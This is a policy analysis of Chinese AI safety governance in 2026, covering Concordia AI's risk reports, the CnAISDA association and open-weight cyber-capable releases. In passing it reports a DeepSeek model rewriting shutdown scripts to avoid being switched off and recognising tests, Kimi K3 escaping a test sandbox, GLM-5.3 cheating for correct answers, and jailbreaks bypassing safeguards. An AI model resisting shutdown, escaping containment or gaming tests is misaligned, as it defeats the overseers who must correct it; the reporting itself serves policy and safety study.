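By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to AI Safety in China's announcement of Concordia AI's report on the first quarter. One plausible reason is that companies know how to train models to refuse requests for malware, and Chinese regulators already require them to test other kinds of refusals. A model could resist shutdown without a user asking it to, so there is no obvious request to train it to refuse.

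Concordia AI found no improvement in keeping AI under human control. This is inconvenient for Beijing because human control is the goal that Chinese leaders stress most abroad.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, at the World AI Conference. On August 12 it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold", which the headline does not identify. If this was the framework's yellow line, the framework would call for stronger safeguards and, for open models, a staged release. If it was a cutoff within the index, crossing it would mean only that a model had scored higher than Concordia AI was comfortable with. The change from percentage increases to severalfold ones may also be partly due to the new version, if it introduced harder tests or a different scale.

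Whatever the threshold was, Concordia AI is an outside monitor and cannot make a developer act on it. The clearest sign of restraint in the following weeks was Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then other users got access, and Z.ai published the full weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. The open-weight framework recommends these steps for the yellow zone. But Z.ai cited the model's dual-use risks as its reason, and nothing ties the decision to Concordia AI's index.

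### The test DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek instead commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed on its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no right to revise or veto the findings. This was a considerable change for DeepSeek, which had received an F from the Future of Life Institute a few months earlier.

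The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in every domain. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeded human baselines on selected tests and might make it easier to troubleshoot experiments or interpret DNA. Such scores would put it in the yellow zone under the illustrative yellow line above, but Concordia AI does not assign it a zone in its summary of the findings.

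The results on loss of control are more surprising. The model had limited ability to copy or improve itself, yet without additional guardrails it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With them, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI warned that the model often recognized typical tests of this behavior, so the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

Those two percentages also cast doubt on a choice in the open-weight framework. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without guardrails, and in this test the guardrails cut shutdown resistance by more than two thirds. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and a test the model could recognize,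 but it comes from Concordia AI itself, in the same month.

Guardrails also helped against misuse. Persistent attempts to get around the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI concluded that less capable models can be riskier to deploy than more capable ones, which weakens the case for giving models well below the frontier only light checks.

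The assessment also falls short of the standard that Tse and colleagues set. Concordia AI tested the model only through an online interface, whereas the framework calls for full access to the weights and for malicious retraining. A regulator would need the framework's tests to learn how dangerous a downloaded copy could become.

### Adoption at home and appeal abroad

Z.ai is the first Chinese company to put its name to the lines. The document on open-weight models arrived 21 months after the deadline Z.ai had accepted at Seoul, and it only partly makes up for the delay. It makes recommendations to developers in general, so Z.ai has advised others to suspend a red-zone release without clearly promising to suspend its own.

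No Chinese regulator is known to have adopted the lines. TC260 has its own grades, and it published its 2026 framework more than a year after the red and yellow lines became public. The two could be combined without much trouble if TC260 stated that a model in the red zone automatically receives the top grade. This would add a test for that grade and give the red zone some official weight. Tse and colleagues already cite TC260's advice that open-source developers and communities work together on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses, so they evidently see their work as compatible with TC260's.

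Evidence of foreign adoption is also thin. The Tsinghua University web page of Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, describes the study by Chen and colleagues as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" without naming any. There is better evidence of foreign respect for Concordia AI, the tester. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on the qualifications that outside evaluators of advanced models should have. The office was seeking Concordia AI's advice and had not accepted its thresholds, but if a Chinese limit ever needed verifying, it would help to have a tester that European officials already knew.

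The lines resemble Western company policies closely enough that foreign officials would recognize them. AI Frontiers found that the laboratory's evaluations build on global best practices. The yellow line works much like the Key Risk Indicators that Stelling and colleagues looked for in company frameworks, measurable signals that a model is approaching the most risk a company will accept. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable and to tell the authorities when a model crosses one. Shanghai's lines show some progress toward measurable thresholds but hardly any toward enforcement.

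This similarity makes the lines easier for Washington or Brussels to accept but less useful to Beijing as a distinctively Chinese contribution. A Chinese diplomat could answer that the rules for open weights are new, since Tse and colleagues write that nobody had yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. A United Nations scientific panel has also called for shared, standardized risk thresholds. Developing countries that depend on downloadable models would care how such rules turn out, especially if the yellow zone delays their access.

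A foreign government adopting the lines would still have to remove much of the judgment from them. For biology, it could specify a troubleshooting test, require developers to run it on a maliciously retrained copy of the model, and forbid publication of the weights above a fixed score. Any competent institute with access to the model before release could check compliance. But the rule would be much cruder than the original lines. It would ignore differences in resilience between countries, and developers might train their models to do badly on the test. To get a limit that others could verify, Beijing would have to accept this cruder rule, first for its own open models.

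## The China AI Safety and Development Association

To promote a limit that others can verify, China would have to agree on a test with foreign experts and have someone run it. Several countries have given this kind of work to AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study the risks of advanced AI and sometimes test models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight existing institutions. At its launch in February 2025, it proposed early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks but has not published any since.

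### How the association came about

The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes there, and China signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. A small group of well-connected Chinese experts then worked to get an institute of their own, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews.

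In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The decision didn't specify which risks the system should cover, but some observers took it as support for an AI safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up organizations and websites that seemed to be bids to become that institute.

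Meanwhile, the foreign institutes' international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members. China was not one of them, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations observers were considering for China's absence: Chinese officials might have moved too slowly, the organizers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing might have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

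CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Because it is a coalition, nobody in Beijing had to choose between the rival bidders. Its members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. CAICT wrote the company commitments. The China Center for Information Industry Development has little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect it was included to represent economic development interests.

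The association is centered on Tsinghua University. It uses the university's address and phone number, and its best-known figures work there. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if humans do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association in Paris and has been its main public voice, although its website did not list her. Yi Zeng, who warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction, is connected to the association through the Institute of Automation.

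Fu said the association had government support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a center under China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm that support in public, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). No one has explained who in the government oversees the association. AI Frontiers reported that, as of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

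The association's name varies with the audience. The English version puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese version reverses the order and calls the body a "network".

### Three powers

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is a useful standard because it has done what a threshold would require. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because the model might find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement.

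| Power | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA itself | CnAISDA's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Yes, when a company gives access | None known | Several test models, but none has a known right to early access |
| Publishing results | Yes, with the model's name | None known | CAICT mostly without names, Shanghai AI Laboratory with them |
| Advising regulators | Yes | Part of its purpose, with no known formal channel | Yes, through other bodies |

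Britain's advantage on the first power is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic shared Mythos voluntarily. But the next developer will be under some pressure to share if it expects a government institute to ask and the public expects to see the findings. Chinese developers face no such request from CnAISDA. Paul Triolo, who wrote about the July 2026 World AI Conference for Asia Society, found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory, CnAISDA's most technically capable member, could legally demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also builds its own models, so a rival would have a commercial reason to refuse.

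Publishing evaluations requires much less authority, and CnAISDA could do it now by putting its name on its members' work. It has not done so, perhaps because eight institutions would then share responsibility if one of them gave a powerful Chinese company a bad grade.

CnAISDA's members are well placed to advise on Chinese AI standards. On March 20, 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, which AI Safety in China expects to speed up the writing of national standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. CnAISDA's website presents both men as leading figures of the association. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results. Both men's influence on standards comes through the TC260 group, so they would keep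 it if CnAISDA closed.

The British institute also works with its counterparts under written agreements. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which their institutes aim to share information about emerging capabilities, do joint research on testing and support the international network (Australian Government, 2026). CnAISDA has announced no comparable agreement.

### What it has said about catastrophic risk

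In Paris, CnAISDA distributed its founding initiative in English and Chinese. Singer and colleagues reproduce both texts. The third of the six proposals in the English version urges scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival.

The Chinese text of that sentence proposes giving early warning (预警) about such systems, which a government could do by issuing a bulletin, and does not contain the word "threshold". Both versions mention red lines, but only as something scientists should agree on. A foreign diplomat could quote the English text as a Chinese offer to negotiate thresholds, and a Chinese official could truthfully reply that the original makes no such offer. The difference may be a translator's choice, but like the reversed name, it makes the association look more concerned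 with safety in English.

The first proposal may matter more for open-weight models. It calls for the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, and the Chinese wording, "distribution and operation" (分发和运营), seems to cover publishing weights. But in a newspaper article the same week, Fu disagreed with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, arguing that open models are safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their problems, though she admitted that they are easier to misuse. The association has never publicly reconciled these positions, and would need to if any threshold were set for open-weight models.

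CnAISDA's next major appearance was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where it organized a three-hour plenary on development and safety. This was the first time a main session of the conference had focused on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The session also reissued the company commitments, with five new signatories joining the original 17, but did not define the "frontier" risks.

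Yu's warning was unusually direct for someone in his position, but his own organization did not add misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark until February 2026. Huo's speech at the same session may prove as important. Huo, a planning official, singled out Shanghai AI Laboratory's 45-degree law, the idea behind its red and yellow lines, as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. He praised the principle but did not adopt the numbers.

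A year later, on the evening of July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a smaller, closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure during that year's conference. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means the weakening of people's own thinking. He also presented his team's work on automated evaluation and argued for reproducible tests as a basis for trust.

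Other speakers covered national AI capabilities, safety benchmarks and a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models usually rate how well an organization manages a problem. A company could earn a high rating for its procedures and still own a model that can attack a power grid, so this kind of standard would not replace a capability threshold. The organizers' account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, mentions discussion of mutual recognition of standards but reports no joint test or agreed limit. Foreign officials evidently still see value in meeting with the association, and the closed meeting may have achieved more than its hosts disclosed.

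### Joint testing goes around it

Chinese and foreign institutions have some contact over testing, but CnAISDA has had no visible part in it. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming before mid-2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, for its 2025 study of frontier risks. In 2026 the British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the European AI Office invited Concordia AI, which is not a member of CnAISDA, to its workshop for outside evaluators.

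Politics explains part of this. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the US government put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which bars trade and technology transfer with listed organizations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it gives an American laboratory's lawyers a reason to avoid a joint experiment with a network that includes the academy. Dealing with a single unlisted member is easier. Forming a coalition spared Beijing a choice between institutions, but it makes foreign cooperation harder because a partner has to accept all eight members.

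CnAISDA's leading figures have also made their most specific statements outside the association. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In July 2025 their participants, including Yao, Xue and Fu, signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for global, verifiable red lines on the behavior of AI systems. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, Yao, Bengio and others warned that non-state actors with limited skills might gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the account of that meeting by Tsinghua's AIR, names a Western nonprofit and an Oxford research program as the organizers.

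Scientists who sign a statement risk only their own reputations, but the association represents China and includes two arms of a ministry, so it can hardly endorse a red line that no ministry has approved.

### Competing views of its influence

Singer and colleagues see the association as a victory for people who sincerely fear catastrophic risks, won with the help of a government that mostly wanted to take part in international discussions. In June 2025 they proposed judging the group's early influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the coming Shanghai conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were meager, as Premier Li Qiang's published remarks were close to those of the year before and the commitments remained voluntary. In October Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action and proposed a harder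 test, whether it could help move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

By that standard, the experts have more reason for encouragement in 2026. Xi Jinping attended the conference and called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning systems, which CnAISDA's founding initiative had also called for. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said it contained his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Two months after the speech, TC260's third framework covered loss of control at length.

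CnAISDA deserves little of the credit, though. The party's leaders were already discussing risk warning at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and the scholar who briefed them, Zheng Nanning, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered another explanation in the same DigiChina forum. Lu argued that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are approaching the frontier, Beijing needs to address concerns that foreigners share if it wants to lead. The summer's escapes from test environments would have given Beijing another reason to address those concerns. Arcesati also cautioned that Xi's idea of control may be broader than that of AI safety researchers and cover the preservation of human judgment and power.

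The other half of the Carnegie account, that the state mainly wants a seat abroad, has held up well, but it may now weaken the association's position because Beijing no longer needs CnAISDA to get that seat. In May 2026 China and Britain held a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese co-chair was Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). That month Xi and President Trump also agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. A threshold would be a natural subject for either channel, and the foreign ministry, unlike a university network, can speak for China.

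In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that China's new world AI organization, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. WAICO was established on July 16, 2026, with 29 signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Two days later CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue in the same city, and its hosts still described it as representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. WAICO has not replaced CnAISDA, perhaps because its members are states, many of them developing countries that want training and computing power, while the institutes that know how to test frontier models are mostly in countries that have not joined.

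Geopolitechs was more accurate about political attention. Xi devoted part of his speech to WAICO, and Concordia AI's newsletter headlines from May to October 2026 name TC260 and several Chinese developers but not CnAISDA. Headlines are a crude measure, but a body at the center of Chinese safety policy would probably have appeared in one.

Triolo's view fits the 2026 evidence better than either prediction. He thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing has been building a network in which Shanghai develops the testing tools and institutions in the capital work out which risks to test for. On this view, CnAISDA is one of several meeting points. Triolo thinks the network lacks a trusted way to turn its work into independent national evaluations, and so far CnAISDA has shown no sign of providing one.

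### Setting a threshold or carrying one

CnAISDA has no legal authority, so it cannot set a threshold that binds Chinese companies, and none of its members could order a developer to stop. It could adopt a threshold as a shared recommendation, but its members would have to agree on one. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published red and yellow lines that include loss of control, while CAICT rated loss of control only a medium-to-low priority as recently as November 2025. The industrial development center may well have joined to keep safety from crowding out growth. Any text they all accepted would probably resemble the founding initiative.

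CnAISDA is better suited to promoting a threshold that another body has set. Fu knows how diplomats negotiate, foreign scientists respect Yao, and the July 2026 dialogue showed that Westerners will accept the association's invitations. If the CAC or TC260 adopted the Shanghai laboratory's yellow line for cyberattack, CnAISDA could explain it to the British institute in technical detail, which the foreign ministry would find hard to do alone. Foreign institutes would need some proof that a regulator backed the line, since CnAISDA's endorsement would show only that its own experts approved.

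Until then it could more usefully promote a shared test. Zhou has already asked TC260's working group to explore mutual recognition of test results. A CnAISDA member and a foreign institute could start without anyone's permission by downloading the same Chinese open-weight model, running the same cyberattack evaluation and comparing the scores. If the scores matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's testing. But a threshold for open-weight models has to apply before publication, so the two institutes would eventually need to test an unreleased model. For that, a Chinese regulator would have to give a CnAISDA member the right to demand access.

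## Open-weight releases in 2026 as a test of whether limits bind

No Chinese regulator is known to have given anyone the right to test a model before release, so in 2026 Chinese developers decided for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to publish. Two of them, Z.ai and Moonshot, released some of the world's strongest open-weight models that summer. Their choices are the best available evidence on whether any limit restrains a Chinese company that wants to launch a product.

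Open weights are the hard case partly because nobody can undo a release. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the misuse risk from releasing open-weight models with dangerous capabilities persistent and irreversible.

Holding a model back is also unusually expensive for a Chinese company. Li Zixuan, Z.ai's director of product strategy, has said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by publishing R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that in the American market "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software use a hosted model, whereas customers who download the weights can run the model on their own machines and send no data to China. OpenAI could put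 safeguards around Astra and still sell access to it, but a Chinese developer that withheld its weights would lose many of its foreign users.

The Chinese state benefits from open release too. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, so it helps that foreigners run and improve Chinese models on their own hardware. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can also run a downloaded model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

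Even so, Chinese companies sometimes close models for ordinary business reasons. They cannot charge for downloads, as the Indian think tank Takshashila notes in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot's technicians told a writer for The Strategist that their researchers favored openness while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model (*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*). A withheld model is therefore weak evidence of a safety limit unless the developer explains what risk it was avoiding.

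### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

As far as anyone has reported, the developers made all four of the decisions below themselves.

| Decision | Cyber tests published before the weights | Wait between launch and weights | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | None by the developer | None | None |
| Kimi K3, July | Joint British and American evaluation | 11 days | None |
| GLM-5.3, August | Z.ai's own scores | About two weeks | None, though Z.ai cited cyber risk |
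| Limits on Kimi's cyber offense, October | Not applicable | Not applicable | None known |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16. Z.ai reported no results of its own on cyberattack capabilities or safeguards, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Z.ai had signed the AIIA commitments, which call for red-teaming before release and disclosure of a model's risks. It may have run the tests without publishing the results, but then outsiders could not tell whether the commitments had made any difference.

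CAISI published its own results three weeks after the release. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its launch, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits without overtly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

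AISI's estimate was similar. On its tests, GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 also cost less to use than the Claude models of similar ability. A long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with those Claude models.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 as a hosted service and promised the weights for later that month. The delay gave the two governments time to test the model before anyone could download it. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores how far a model gets toward taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran code of its own choosing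 on the target. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would have been a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

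Moonshot uploaded the weights on July 27, four days after the assessment came out and a day ahead of schedule. The findings were fairly reassuring, and a threshold set at the level of the best American models would not have stopped the release. But Moonshot had named no score that would have made it wait, and neither government had any authority over it. The weights were already public when Kimi K3 got past the British institute's test sandbox in August, though Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, credits the sandbox finding to the American company Frontier Security.

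### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

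Z.ai writes on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the stage that refines an existing model. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, because it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. But it had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On another exploitation test, with up to six hours per task, it solved 130 of 869 tasks, up from 39.

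Z.ai delayed the weights because of a dangerous capability, which is the right kind of reason for a threshold. But the company did not say what score made the delay necessary, and it fixed the length of the delay in advance. A laboratory applying a threshold would have held the weights until the model met some condition, however long that took. Moonshot had taken 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights and gave no safety reason for the wait, so Z.ai's delay was only about three days longer than a rival's ordinary launch schedule. Z.ai also sold access to the hosted model while the weights were pending, and it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, in the same period.

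The two-week delay may still have helped by giving software owners a little more time to fix flaws found in testing before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai had tested the model with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

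Z.ai's safeguards were less useful. The company screened risky requests, monitored what the model did, and trained it to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carried over to downloaded copies. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, after the weights had been released, and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Later that month, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues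 also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3.

Testers with less at stake found similar abilities. On October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular had the model carry out successful multistage attacks and, in separate tests, found that it violated instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

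OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have stopped the release of GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.3, and still fell short of Critical, which Astra was the first model to reach. A lower threshold that required adequate safeguards before release, like OpenAI's High level, would have been much harder for Z.ai to satisfy. Hardly any safeguard is adequate if users can remove it, so a strict reading would have kept GLM-5.3 closed. The open-weight framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November is more lenient, since it accepts a staged release in the yellow zone.

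The AIIA commitments cannot easily explain Z.ai's change of behavior either, because they were the same in June and August. The model's abilities and the politics had both changed. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, which gave Z.ai a reason to look responsible. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release immediately also advertises its abilities.

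Moonshot changed course in October, when Concordia AI reported that it had curbed cyber offense in Kimi. The company is not known to have tied the change to a threshold or to have acted on an official order. Such a limit can protect the hosted service and future models, but not the copies of Kimi K3 that people downloaded in July. If Moonshot acted voluntarily, the change shows some concern about misuse, or at least about its reputation.

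### The argument among Chinese experts

Chinese scholars know that a release is irreversible. In May, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern that neither the developer nor the regulator can track a model once people have modified it and passed it on. He also described open weights as infrastructure with implications for China's sovereignty. He sees the weights as a protection as well as a danger, because a country that holds them cannot lose access to the model.

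A senior engineer at Z.ai took a more relaxed view in July, telling Cheung and Wang that the most advanced models are so large that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them. The United States has the computing power, the engineer argued, but it already has stronger models. Computing power does limit anyone who wants to run a model for thousands of users, but an attacker may need only one successful attempt, and AISI's $46 run suggests that a single attempt is affordable. Users have also posted 37 versions of GLM-5.3 converted to lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run.

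Huang Li, a scholar whose research had support from a major state fund, has proposed something close to a red line for open weights. Her proposed negative list would bar publication of any model whose weights could be used to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability clause would have prohibited GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, and probably every good coding model. To make the list workable, a regulator would have to replace "could be used" with a test and a score.

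Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a gentler scheme at the May roundtable. Developers of basic models would register them with the government, strategic and frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and core technology affecting national security would normally stay closed. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on this kind of tiered system. Part of their evidence is that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the same logic to the public in late July. They acknowledge that the idea is still only under discussion among legal scholars and in party media.

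Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the state, not on how much damage it could do. A harmless model that revealed a Chinese breakthrough in training might belong in the top tier, while a model trained with well-known methods might not, even if it could help novices make a pathogen. The government's actions so far are similarly ambiguous.

### Safety or secrecy in the export controls

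Since June 2026 Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The risk consultancy RANE, summarizing a Reuters report of July 7, says officials also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offense under the National Security Law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

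On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, but companies could not freely deploy them overseas. It also reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

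The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and parts of the draft fit that aim. Letting foreigners use a hosted model is safer than giving them the weights, because the operator can monitor what they do. But allowing only hosted access is also the obvious rule for a government trying to keep its technology at home, since the weights stay on the company's servers.

Other parts of the policy are easier to explain as efforts to keep technology secret than as safety measures. Making it an offense to leak technology protects a model's owner but not a hospital attacked with the model. In July regulators were discussing how to prevent offshore chip companies from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, which has no connection to dangerous capabilities. Export controls apply only at the border, but a model that helps criminals write attack code is just as dangerous inside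 China. Simplified licensing for open-source exports also suggests a motive other than safety, because a safety regulator would be strictest about the one form of release that nobody can reverse.

*The Silicon Curtain*, a commentary in China AI Dispatch, interprets the plans as an attempt to gain leverage. If the world builds on Chinese models, Beijing could threaten to withhold access. The timing is consistent with this interpretation. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Washington used export controls to block foreigners from both models, and Beijing may have wanted a similar power.

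The export controls therefore seem designed more for secrecy and leverage than for safety. They could still become useful for safety, because they would create an office that sees some models before foreigners can download them. But the published accounts of the draft mention no test of dangerous capabilities, so the office would have no stated ground for refusing a model like GLM-5.3.

### Whether testing before release will tighten

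Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference on July 17 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in the translation used by The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, disagrees with the many foreign observers who took the line as a decision in favor of open weights. He points out that Xi's next theme was security and controllability, and that Chinese policy regularly demands both development and security without explaining how to choose between them. The phrase about openness also dates to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

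The consultancy Trivium China, in *Regulating open source* (2026), accepts that Beijing will not abandon open source while Chinese models are so popular abroad. But it expects China to put more effort into AI safety, potentially with stronger controls on releasing models and distributing their weights. These positions are compatible, because a government can encourage companies to publish models and still require each one to be tested first. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards already envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models, but allowing such testing is much weaker than making publication depend on it.

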